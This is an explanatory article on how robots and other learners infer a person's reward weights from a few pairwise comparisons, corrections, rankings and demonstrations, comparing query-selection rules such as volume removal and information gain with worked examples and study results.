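# Learning a person's preferences from a small number of questions and corrections

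## How a learner can infer what a person wants from a few answers

Preference learning is a family of methods that a robot or computer program, here called the learner, uses to work out what a person wants from that person's judgements of its behaviour. For example, a household robot can learn how far to keep a hot drink from a laptop, and a language model can learn which kind of reply its users like. The learner starts with little information about the person, collects judgements, and changes its behaviour to fit them. Giving judgements takes time and patience, so much of the research concerns how well a learner can do with a few dozen answers or fewer.

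### Why people compare options

Scores are an obvious thing to ask a person for, but they are hard to give precisely. In a post for general readers, the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of someone who watches a robot grasp an object and must rate the grasp from 0 to 10. Most people could give a number, but few could justify choosing a 6 over a 7. A learner that treats these scores as exact will fit its behaviour to noise.

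The person could instead show the robot what to do, which works well for some tasks but badly on arms with many joints. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, worked with two robots whose arms have seven degrees of freedom each. To demonstrate a movement on such an arm, a person must set both the hand's position and the whole arm's posture at every moment, and keep them consistent throughout. People also find it hard to perform aggressive driving manoeuvres on request, according to Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that even experts usually give imperfect demonstrations, and that what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate.

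Comparing two finished movements is much easier for the person. Jain and colleagues liken it to web search, where anyone can click on the better of two results, even though hardly anyone could name the best page for a query.

Limited evidence supports the claim that comparing is easier. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) had 12 people answer ten questions per task about how a robot arm should carry a mug of coffee. It compared their workload ratings with those of 12 other people who had guided an arm by hand in an earlier study. People who answered questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for those who guided the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and without the physical part the two groups were nearly level. The questions reduced physical effort, but two groups of 12 are too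 small to settle whether they also reduced mental effort.

Making many comparisons also becomes tiresome. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of robots for people with paralysis, participants reported a heavier burden when they compared every possible pair of settings than when they told the robot in their own words what to change. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts tried two interfaces and mostly preferred the one that let them explore many behaviours at once, although one of the best performers found comparing pairs quicker and less demanding.

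A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. Twenty answers can therefore identify one possibility among about a million, but only if the person makes no mistakes and every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Real answers give much less information than this, so a learner needs a model of what the answers mean.

### From a choice to a belief about weights

A robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this task in simulation. The robot at first planned only for a short path, so it carried the cup straight over the laptop, and the simulated owner disliked this.

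A trajectory is one complete movement from start to goal, and a feature is a number that describes a trajectory. This example uses two features. Clearance is the smallest distance between the cup and the laptop, in units of 10 centimetres, and speed is measured in units of 0.1 metres per second. The symbol φ stands for the list of features, in that order. Suppose trajectory A passes the laptop at 20 centimetres and moves at 0.1 metres per second, while trajectory B passes at 10 centimetres and moves at 0.2 metres per second. Then φ(A) = (2, 1) and φ(B) = (1, 2).

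A reward function turns the features into one number for how much the person likes the trajectory. In the simplest case, which Bıyık and Sadigh, Jain and colleagues and Losey and colleagues all adopt, it is a weighted sum:

R = w·φ = w₁ × clearance + w₂ × speed

The learner must find the weights w. A cautious owner with weights (3, 1) gives A a reward of 7 and B a reward of 5. An impatient owner with weights (1, 3) gives A a reward of 5 and B a reward of 7.

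A question (the papers call it a query) is a set of options, here A and B, from which the person picks the better one. The answer depends on the difference between the feature lists, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B), because the difference in reward is w·ψ. For this pair ψ = (1, −1), since A offers one more unit of clearance and one less of speed. A pair that passes the laptop at 50 and 40 centimetres, with the same difference in speed, would have the same ψ, so the two questions are interchangeable under a weighted sum. But an owner may care a great deal about the difference between 10 and 20 centimetres and not at all about the difference between 40 and 50, which a weighted sum cannot represent unless a designer builds it into the features.

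People also make mistakes, most of all when the options are nearly as good as each other. The answer model allows for this by giving each answer a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.5. When A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88, and when it is higher by 5, the probability is above 0.99. The formula comes from earlier work on human choice in psychology and statistics, where it is named after Luce or after Bradley and Terry.

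The learner's belief is a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer, the learner applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose only the cautious and the impatient owner are possible, both are equally likely at first, and the person picks A. The products are 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the cautious owner and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the impatient one. They sum to 0.50, so the cautious owner now has probability 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. If the person makes the same choice on a second pair with the same ψ, this probability rises to 0.98.

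| Candidate weights | w·ψ | P(A) | Belief at the start | After one choice of A | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), cautious | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| (1, 3), impatient | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

If the second answer had been B, the two answers would have cancelled out and the belief would have returned to 0.50. One correct answer is therefore enough to offset one slip, and the learner never permanently rules out a candidate. The multiplication is valid only if a person's slips on different questions are unrelated. Someone who sees the same pair twice will probably remember and repeat the first answer, so the second answer should change the belief less than the multiplication does.

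The size of the weights matters too. Divide both candidates by ten, to (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), and each owner still ranks all trajectories as before, but w·ψ shrinks to 0.2 and one choice of A lifts the belief only from 0.50 to 0.55. The direction of the weights thus describes what the person wants, and their length describes how far the learner can rely on the answers. Bıyık and Sadigh cap the length at 1, since ranking alone cannot fix it. (The weights in the table exceed that cap; larger units for the weights and correspondingly smaller ones for the features would bring them under it and leave every probability as it is.)

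With only two candidates, the update is simple enough to do by hand. In practice the weights can take any value, and the belief has no simple formula. Bıyık and Sadigh approximate it with 1,000 sample weight vectors. They draw these with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits likely weights more often than unlikely ones.

How much the learner gains from an answer depends heavily on the pair offered, even when the person's effort is the same. Suppose the learner must tell the cautious owner, (3, 1), from a slightly less cautious one, (2, 1). Both would probably choose A over B, with probabilities 0.88 and 0.73, so a choice of A raises the learner's belief that the owner is the cautious one only from 0.5 to 0.55. If the learner instead offers a pair with ψ = (2, −5), the safer path has 20 centimetres more clearance but is half a metre per second slower. The first owner leans towards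 the safer path and the second towards the faster one, so a single choice of the safer path raises that belief from 0.5 to 0.73.

### Asking, or proposing and being corrected

A learner can use this method in two ways. The first is to ask questions, choosing each one for what the answer is likely to reveal. The options in a question may all be ones the person would reject in daily use. For example, to find out how an owner trades clearance against speed, the learner might show one trajectory that is very slow and another that passes very close to the edge of the laptop. The owner can judge both on a screen, so the question risks only some wasted time.

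In the second way, the learner shows its current best guess and the person improves on it. Jain and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which the robot ranks a set of trajectories by its current weights, the person either accepts the top one or returns a somewhat better one, and the robot shifts its weights in favour of the better one. A correction is also a comparison, because it means the returned trajectory has a higher reward than the proposed one, but the person supplies the second option instead of the learner. In the laptop simulation of Losey and colleagues, the person pushes the arm while it moves, and after four such corrections the robot planned a path clear of the laptop by itself.

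Proposing lets the robot do useful work from the first day. But the owner won't correct a proposal that is good enough, so the robot may never learn about weights that have made no difference so far. For example, an owner whose desk is always clear of other objects will not teach the robot how to treat a vase.

These two ways of working have different aims, and researchers measure them differently. Regret, which Jain and colleagues use, is the average shortfall of the learner's proposals by the person's own scoring:

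Regret over T rounds = (1/T) × the sum over all rounds of [R(best available trajectory) − R(proposed trajectory)]

Here R uses the person's true weights. Suppose the cautious owner's robot proposes B in the first two of ten rounds and A in the other eight. Each proposal of B falls short of A by 7 − 5 = 2, so the regret over the ten rounds is (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4. Every poor proposal adds to the regret, so regret measures how well the learner serves the person while it is still learning.

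The alignment score measures how well the learner knows the weights at a given point, whatever it took to get there. Bıyık and Sadigh compute it as the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learner's estimate ŵ, which is the average of the belief:

m = (w·ŵ) / (|w| |ŵ|)

A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. In the worked example, where the truth is (3, 1), the estimate before any answer is (2, 2), which already scores 0.89. After one answer, the score rises to 0.995. A high score can be misleading, because the first estimate scored 0.89 only because the two candidates were fairly close together, and a learner with that alignment could not yet choose between A and B.

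The two measures can rank learners in opposite orders. With the cautious owner and only A and B on offer, an estimate of (3, −1) has the wrong sign on the speed weight and an alignment of 0.80, but it leads to A, so its regret is zero. An estimate of (1, 1.1) has a better alignment, 0.87, but it leads to B, so its regret is higher. The first learner's error would show on another task, such as one with no laptop in the way, where it would move as slowly as it could. Alignment is therefore the more natural measure for someone who wants to use the learned weights on new tasks, and regret for someone who has to use the robot in the meantime. Both measures require the true weights, which the experimenter sets in a simulation, so nobody can compute either measure directly for a real person.

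### Where the methods came from

Two papers from 2012 tested how well a learner could do with few comparisons. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked a simulated expert to compare pairs of short movements. Their learner kept a probability distribution over policies (rules for choosing actions), whereas later work keeps one over reward weights. On a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, 50 chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, but choosing questions barely helped on two of their four problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *APRIL*, had a simulated expert rank each new attempt against the best so far. After about 15 attempts, their learner had caught up with a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. They took their selection rule from earlier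 work on online recommendation and on helping users find good settings for computer-generated images. Jain and colleagues first published their correction-based method in 2013. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues introduced a learner that composes its own questions about the weights of a reward function. Composing each question took so long that the person had to wait, so in 2018 Bıyık and Sadigh generated questions in batches. *APReL* (2021), which documents a software library for such methods, begins its account of the field with the 2017 work.

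## Choosing the features, the starting belief and the form of the answer

Before a learner asks its first question, its designer has chosen which features enter the reward function, which weights are treated as likely at the start, and what kind of answer the person can give. The features and the starting belief determine how many possibilities the learner must tell apart, and the form of the answer limits how many one reply can rule out. Together, these choices set the minimum number of answers the learner needs, however well it chooses its questions.

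### The fewest answers that could be enough

Suppose a learner asks N questions and the person answers each by choosing one of two options. There are at most 2^N different sequences of answers, so the learner can finish with at most 2^N different estimates of the weights, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. To serve every possible person, the learner needs enough estimates that every possible direction of the weights is close to one of them.

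For four features, take "close" to mean an alignment score of at least 0.95, which is an angle θ of about 18 degrees. In four dimensions, the share of all directions that lie within θ of a given estimate is

share = (θ − sin θ × cos θ) / π

with θ in radians. For θ = 0.3176 the share comes to 0.0067, or about 1/150, so the learner needs at least 150 estimates. Seven answers can lead to only 128, so some people would have to give at least eight, even if they never made a mistake. Raising the target to 0.99 shrinks the share to about 1/1,670 and lifts the minimum to 11.

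| Number of features | Share of directions within alignment 0.95 | Minimum number of perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/10 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/150 | 8 |
| 6 | 1/1,900 | 11 |
| 8 | 1/23,000 | 15 |
| 10 | 1/263,000 | 19 |
| 30 | 1/(6 × 10¹⁵) | 53 |

Each extra feature adds slightly under two answers, on average, to the minimum needed. Real sessions need more than the minimum. If someone picks the better option 88% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.47 bits, which alone raises the number of answers needed for four features from 8 to about 15.

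A designer who knows something about people's wishes can lower the minimum number of answers. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, wrote four features for a simulated car so that people should want more of each, then ruled out negative weights. This leaves one in 16 of the possible weight directions and lowers the minimum from eight answers to four. This reduction depends on the designers being right about the signs, because the learner can never learn that a driver wants less of a feature.

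Designers who are unsure what matters tend to add features, which makes a person's preferences harder to learn. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the learner 30 candidate features of a flight, but the simulated evaluators judge by only some of them. Learning 30 free weights takes at least 53 perfect answers. If the learner were told that exactly four features counted, but not which four, there would be 27,405 possible sets. Finding the right set would take about 15 perfect answers and learning its weights another eight, 23 in all. Assuming that most weights are zero therefore reduces the number of answers needed when the assumption is true.

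Leaving out a feature that matters is worse than including one that doesn't, since no number of answers can teach the learner a weight for it. (A person whose answers fit no weighting well may be judging by something that is not on the list.)

### What the reward function can express

A weighted sum has few unknowns because the designer has fixed the shape of every feature. For example, Katz and colleagues wrote the speed feature of their car as −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed and 1 is the speed they took to be ideal. A larger weight means that keeping to this speed matters more, but no weight can express a preference for driving at 0.8.

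Three alternatives relax this restriction, but each relies on something else instead. The numbers of answers below come from different tasks, so they show roughly how many answers each method uses but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Reward model | What it relies on | Answers from each person |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of written features | The list is complete and every feature has the right shape | 15 |
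| Gaussian process | There are few features, and similar trajectories have similar rewards | 15 |
| Written features plus one learned feature | The network's inputs contain whatever the list lacks | 100 |
| Neural network pretrained on other tasks | The new task resembles earlier ones, for which many comparisons exist | 36 to 100 |

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and it lets the reward rise and fall with the features in any smooth way. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use one in place of the weighted sum. Their learner assumes that the rewards of two trajectories are correlated, and that the correlation falls with the distance between their feature lists:

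correlation = exp(−c × distance²)

The designer sets the constant c. The paper's full formula also subtracts a term that fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. With c = 1, the correlation is 0.37 between trajectories one unit apart and 0.02 between trajectories two units apart. In the laptop example, an answer about passing at 10 centimetres would shift the estimate for 20 centimetres considerably and the estimate for 30 centimetres very little. The learner could therefore represent an owner who cares about clearance only close to the laptop, which a weighted sum of clearance and speed cannot do.

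The drawback is that each answer is informative only about trajectories close to the ones shown. Two features produce few combinations to cover, but ten features with three levels each produce 59,049. The computation also becomes heavy as features are added. For both reasons, Bıyık and colleagues restrict the method to a few features.

They tested it on a robot arm that played a kind of mini-golf and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, without telling the robot the scores or where the targets were. Each person then answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions. The Gaussian process predicted 74% of the test answers, against 62% for both a weighted sum and a Gaussian process trained on random questions. People rated its final shot 6.9 out of 9, against 3.4 for the weighted sum and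 5.1 for the Gaussian process trained on random questions.

The ratings are stronger evidence than the test answers. Ten people answered five test questions each, so a difference of 12 percentage points is only six answers out of 50. The task also suited the Gaussian process, because a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the robot's range and so can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

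The mini-golf task also shows that the minimum number of answers depends on what the learner has to find out. Eight targets can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but fifteen answers to two-option questions can distinguish at most 32,768 cases, so no method could have learned everyone's full order. Finding one favourite among eight known targets takes only three perfect answers.

A system can also keep the written features and learn an additional one from the person's answers. Katz and colleagues gave a small neural network the car's position across the road, its distance from another car, its heading and its speed. The network's single output became a fifth feature in the weighted sum. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, then 75 test questions. The network had about 600 adjustable numbers but trained on only 70 of each driver's 100 answers, so many settings would have fitted equally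 well. Katz and colleagues trained it 40 times for each driver and kept the five versions that best predicted the other 30 answers.

Adding the learned feature raised accuracy on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the written features already predicted best. With the written features alone, the learner's best trajectory was almost identical for 14 of the drivers, so their answers had done little to personalise the car. The trajectories differed from driver to driver once the learned feature was added.

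This moves some of the designer's work from choosing features to choosing the network's inputs. The network received only the distance between the two cars, so it could not distinguish driving ahead of the other car from driving behind it. When Katz and colleagues added an input that made this distinction possible, the result for one driver showed a preference for being in front. A hundred answers per person is also far more than the few dozen most of these methods aim for.

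Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, replaced the written features with a neural network that computes the reward directly from the robot's states and actions. Such a network needs thousands of comparisons when trained from scratch, so they first trained it on ten other simulated tasks, with 25 variations of each and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program labelled all 1.5 million comparisons using reward functions that people had already written for those tasks.

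The pretraining is meant to give the network a starting point from which it can adapt quickly. For each old task, the program takes a training step on that task's comparisons and measures the remaining error. It then shifts the starting point so that the error after such a step will be smaller. On a new task, whenever new answers arrive, the learner returns to this starting point and refits the network to all the answers so far. The pretrained network acts as a starting belief, although the method never computes a probability for each candidate reward.

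With simulated answers, this took one-twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE, an earlier method that uses no data from other tasks, needed to perform about as well. That still meant 200 comparisons for closing a window and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. The trials with real people used fewer comparisons, with 36 and 48 for two simple simulated movements, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. One expert gave most of the answers. Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, answered comparisons for one of the simple movements, and the results got worse once fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

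This is evidence that the method can work with a human teacher, but not much evidence of how well an untrained owner would do. Pretraining can also hinder learning. Hejna and Sadigh expect a network trained from scratch to do better than a pretrained one when the new task differs greatly from the old ones, and they suspect pretraining constrained the network too much on the door task.

### Starting from a demonstration

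A person's own attempt at the task can also supply the starting belief. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, first ask the person to steer the robot through the task and then refine the result with questions. They return to the weighted sum, and before any demonstration they treat all weight vectors of length up to 1 as equally likely. A demonstration changes this to

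starting belief in w ∝ exp(β × w·φ(demonstration))

The constant β represents how much the learner should rely on the demonstration. When there are several demonstrations, the learner adds up their features. Suppose the owner in the laptop example demonstrates trajectory A and β is 1. A learner that considered the cautious owner (3, 1) and the impatient owner (1, 3) equally likely would compare exp(7) with exp(5) and give the cautious owner a probability of 0.88.

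The formula is a shortcut that skips dividing each candidate's figure by the total for all the trajectories the person could have shown, even though this total differs between candidates. For example, when the candidates are the cautious owner and the slightly less cautious one, (2, 1), the shortcut gives the cautious owner a probability of 0.88 after a demonstration of A. If A and B were the only possible demonstrations, the full calculation would give 0.55, since both owners usually prefer A. A low β makes this overconfidence less harmful.

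In simulation, a learner given one demonstration needed ten questions to reach a level of alignment that otherwise took 30 questions on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on a task where an arm reached past an obstacle. The demonstrations came from a planner that knew the true weights, and few people could demonstrate as well.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one on the landing task and, at first, on the driving task, but worse on the arm task. Palan and colleagues attribute the arm result to the difficulty of demonstrating well on an arm, because several poor demonstrations concentrate the learner's belief in the wrong region, which the questions must then correct.

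Including the demonstration among the options protects against this. The person compares it with two new trajectories, and the best of the three carries over to the next question, so there is always at least one reasonable option. Palan and colleagues tried this with the worst and the best of 100 simulated demonstrations. On the landing task, ten such questions did as well as about 20 ordinary ones when they started from the worst demonstration, and as well as about 15 when they started from the best.

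Demonstrations should also come before questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that a demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, because the robot doesn't choose it, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing a demonstration. They offer a proof that demonstrations followed by questions yield at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof holds for one question. With several, the robot chooses each question for its immediate gain, which may not maximize the total gain, so putting demonstrations first is sensible but not guaranteed to be the best order.

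Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Significantly more people thought the arm did the task better when trained with questions, and significantly more would choose that system again. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the computer to prepare each question. The study supports adding questions to a demonstration. Nobody trained the arm with questions alone, so the evidence for adding a demonstration to questions comes from the simulations.

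### Picking one, ranking and "about equal"

A question can offer more than two options. Picking the best of five gives at most 2.3 bits of information. Ranking three gives at most 2.6 bits, because there are six possible orders. Palan and colleagues model a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

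For example, suppose the laptop case also includes a trajectory C, which passes at 5 centimetres and moves at 0.3 metres per second. The cautious owner, with weights (3, 1), gives A, B and C rewards of 7, 5 and 4.5. She picks A first with probability 0.82 and then B over C with probability 0.62, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.51. An owner with weights (3, 2) gives the same trajectories rewards of 8, 7 and 7.5. Both owners are most likely to pick A first, so their first choices do little to distinguish them, but the second owner is more likely to rank C second than B.

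In simulations of the driving and landing tasks, rankings beat single picks with both three and five options, and ranking three did as well as picking the best of five. These results are per question and don't account for the work each question takes. Someone who ranks five trajectories by comparing them in pairs may need seven comparisons. If those were seven separate questions, the person would have to watch up to 14 trajectories instead of five, so ranking reduces the number of trajectories to watch more than the number of comparisons to make.

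Two options can be so similar that any choice between them is a guess. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let the person answer "about equal", and add a threshold δ to the answer model for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

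The three probabilities always sum to 1. When δ is 0, the third is 0 and the model reduces to the ordinary answer model. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their simulations. If A and B are equally good, P(A) and P(B) are then each 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, and the person answers "about equal" with probability 6.39 × 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.46.

| R(A) − R(B) | P(A) | P(about equal) | P(B) | P(B) without the third answer |
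|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The cautious owner's rewards for A and B differ by 2. She picks the wrong one 12% of the time when she has to choose between them, but only 5% of the time when the third answer is available. She also picks A less often with the third answer available, but a learner trying to tell her from the impatient owner still gets more information from each answer, an average of 0.52 bits instead of 0.47.

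The new answer, "about equal", can also be informative. Suppose the learner assigns a probability of one third each to the cautious owner, the impatient owner and a balanced owner with weights (2, 2). A forced choice between A and B leaves the balanced owner's probability at exactly one third, whichever option the person picks. An answer of "about equal" raises it to 0.51, because the balanced owner gives that answer about twice as often as each of the others.

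A simpler way to avoid forced guesses is to let people skip a question, as Hejna and Sadigh did when some of their pairs looked identical. A skipped question still counts toward the budget, but their learner gains nothing from it.

In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, allowing the third answer made wrong answers rarer and learning faster. But the simulated people followed the formula exactly, with the same δ that the learner assumed. A real person's δ is unknown and probably varies. The paper describes how to learn δ along with the weights, but its studies with real people (15 on simulated tasks and 12 on a robot arm) used only forced choices.

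## Choosing one question at a time

Once the designer has fixed the features, the starting belief and the form of the answer, the learner must decide what to ask. Most methods repeat the same four steps:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Score each candidate question by how useful its answer should be, on average over the sample.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
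4. Update the belief with the answer and start again.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 weight vectors and scored 500,000 candidate questions, each a pair of movements generated from random control inputs. Choosing each question therefore required computing about 50 million answer probabilities.

A learner can also compose a question from scratch. An optimisation program starts with two movements from the same initial position and adjusts their control inputs until the score stops improving. This can produce pairs that no random pool contains, but the search is slow, and participants in the study by Palan and colleagues complained about its slowness.

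Sampling takes time too. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, speed it up with a simpler answer model. It gives a candidate a factor of 1 if the candidate's weights favour the option that the person chose, and exp(−|w·ψ|) if they favour the other one. The update is the same as before for the laptop pair with ψ = (1, −1), on which the cautious owner (3, 1) and the impatient owner (1, 3) disagree. But an answer that every candidate favours no longer changes the belief. If the person picks the safer option, the cautious owner and the slightly less cautious one, (2, 1), both get a factor of 1, whereas the full model would favour the cautious owner a little.

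The loop is greedy, meaning it picks the question that looks best now without planning later ones. A plan for three questions needs a first question, a second for each of the two possible answers, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of answers. That makes seven choices from the pool, so 500,000 candidates give about 8 × 10³⁹ plans. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, as Bıyık and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

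### Volume removal

The method depends on the score in step 2, and in 2017 Sadigh and colleagues used one called volume removal. The "volume" is the total of the products in Bayes' rule before the learner rescales them, and it is less than 1. In the first worked example it was 0.50, so the answer had removed half of the original 1. The learner asks the question that is expected to remove the most volume.

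Let p(a) be the probability of answer a, averaged over the belief. If the person gives answer a, the total falls from 1 to p(a), so the answer removes 1 − p(a). The learner expects that answer with probability p(a), which gives

expected volume removed = sum over answers of p(a) × (1 − p(a)) = 1 − sum over answers of p(a)²

Choosing the question that splits the candidates evenly works well for a person who never makes mistakes, because the answer rules out half of them. It goes wrong when people make mistakes. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot considers every preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking whether the person would like 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range evenly, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

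In the extreme case, the learner shows the same movement twice. A short proof shows that no question with two options can score higher than this one:

- Let p be the average probability of the first answer, so that the second has probability 1 − p.
- The score is then 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which equals ½ − 2(p − ½)².
- The squared term cannot be negative, so the score is never above ½, and it reaches ½ exactly when p = ½.
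- If the two options are identical, ψ = 0, so w·ψ = 0 and the answer model gives each answer a probability of ½ for every possible w.
- The average is therefore ½ and the score is ½, the highest possible.

With K identical options, the same reasoning gives a score of 1 − 1/K, again the maximum. (The proof printed in *Asking Easy Questions* squares each candidate's probability before averaging, which does not match the formula that the learner computes, but the conclusion is the same.)

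A learner that asked ten questions, each comparing two identical options, would remove all but 1/1,024 of the volume without changing its belief, because every candidate loses the same share and rescaling restores what was lost. Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation, which usually stops at some other pair before it reaches an identical one.

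### Information gain

Their replacement is information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. It measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. For a choice with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The information gain of a question is

H(weights) − average over answers of H(weights after the answer)

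This is awkward to compute, since it requires a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. An equivalent form needs only the answer model:

H(answer) − average over weights of H(answer, given those weights)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, or how close to guessing someone with those weights would be. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. Computed from a sample of M weight vectors, the formula becomes

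(1/M) × sum over weights w and answers a of P(a | w) × log₂( P(a | w) / p(a) )

and takes about as much computing as volume removal.

Three questions for the laptop's owner show how the two rules differ. The owner is equally likely to be cautious or impatient. In question A, the two options are identical. In question B, the first option has about 15 centimetres more clearance and is about 0.15 metres per second slower. In question C, the first option has about 17 centimetres more clearance and is only about 0.04 metres per second slower, so either type of owner would lean towards it.

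| Question | Cautious owner picks the first option | Impatient owner picks the first option | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| C | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.21 bits |

In questions A and B, the first option has an average probability of 0.5, so both get the top score for volume removal and the learner might ask either. The answer to each question also has an entropy of 1 bit. In question A the owners are guessing, so each owner's choice has an entropy of 1 bit too, which leaves no information gain. In question B each owner's choice has an entropy of only 0.286 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.714 bits.

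The cautious owner's answer to question C is more predictable than the impatient owner's. The average probability of the first option is 0.795, which gives an entropy of 0.732 bits. The entropy is 0.081 bits for the cautious owner's choice and 0.971 for the impatient owner's. Subtracting their average, 0.526, from 0.732 gives an information gain of 0.206 bits. The person usually picks the first option, which raises the probability that they are the cautious owner only to 0.62. About one time in five they pick the second, which raises the probability that they are the impatient owner to 0.98. Volume removal ranks question C below question A, even though the learner can gain nothing from question A.

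If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero whenever the person had a preference, and both rules would select the most even split. The rules differ only in how they treat human error, so the advantage of information gain depends on how well the answer model describes that error.

### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a single arm on a mobile base) reaching past obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 people with random weights. Information gain aligned the estimate with the true weights faster than volume removal in all four, whether or not the simulated people could answer "about equal". Allowing that third answer helped volume removal, because a question with identical options no longer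 scored highest, but information gain was still faster. The result also held in the three tasks where they repeated the comparison with questions composed from scratch.

The simulated people gave the fewest wrong answers when questions were chosen by information gain, slightly more when they were chosen at random, and far more when they were chosen by volume removal. The gap between information gain and volume removal was largest early in a session. However, the simulated people followed the learner's answer model exactly, which is the most favourable case for information gain because it uses that model to predict their mistakes.

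The study with real people is therefore more important. Fifteen people used the car and tossing simulations, and 12 used a real Fetch robot. They first ranked the features by importance, in plain language, so that they would judge consistently. Each person then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen each question.

| Measure | Car simulation | Tossing simulation | Fetch robot |
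|---|---|---|---|
| Rated ease of choosing between the options | Higher with information gain | Higher with information gain | Higher with information gain |
| Pairs that people could not tell apart | Fewer with information gain | Fewer with information gain | No significant difference |
| Final behaviour | People preferred information gain's | People preferred information gain's | Not tested |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant except for the pairs on the Fetch robot. For the last row, people watched one movement optimised for each set of learned weights and said which suited them better. Bıyık and colleagues skipped this comparison on the Fetch robot because optimising its movements would have taken too long. The evidence that questions became easier is stronger than the evidence that the robot ended up behaving better. The latter consists of one judgement per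 person in each of two simulations.

Information gain has since become the usual choice. Biyik and colleagues replaced volume removal with it in their work on batches, and *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes it as standard, citing the 2019 comparison. Subtracting a penalty for each question from the information gain also gives a rule for when to stop asking.

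### What the greedy guarantee promises

If a person's mistakes on different questions are unrelated, asking other questions first never increases the information gain expected from a question. Two questions therefore cannot each be worthless alone but valuable together, which would make choosing one question at a time fail badly. This property, called submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns. For example, the laptop pair with ψ = (1, −1) yields 0.47 bits about the two owners the first time the learner asks it and, on average, another 0.21 bits the second time.

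A general theorem on submodular functions then guarantees that a greedy list of N questions provides at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible list of N. A greedy list log(1/ε) times as long provides at least 1 − ε of that information, so 30 greedy questions provide at least 95% of the information in the best ten.

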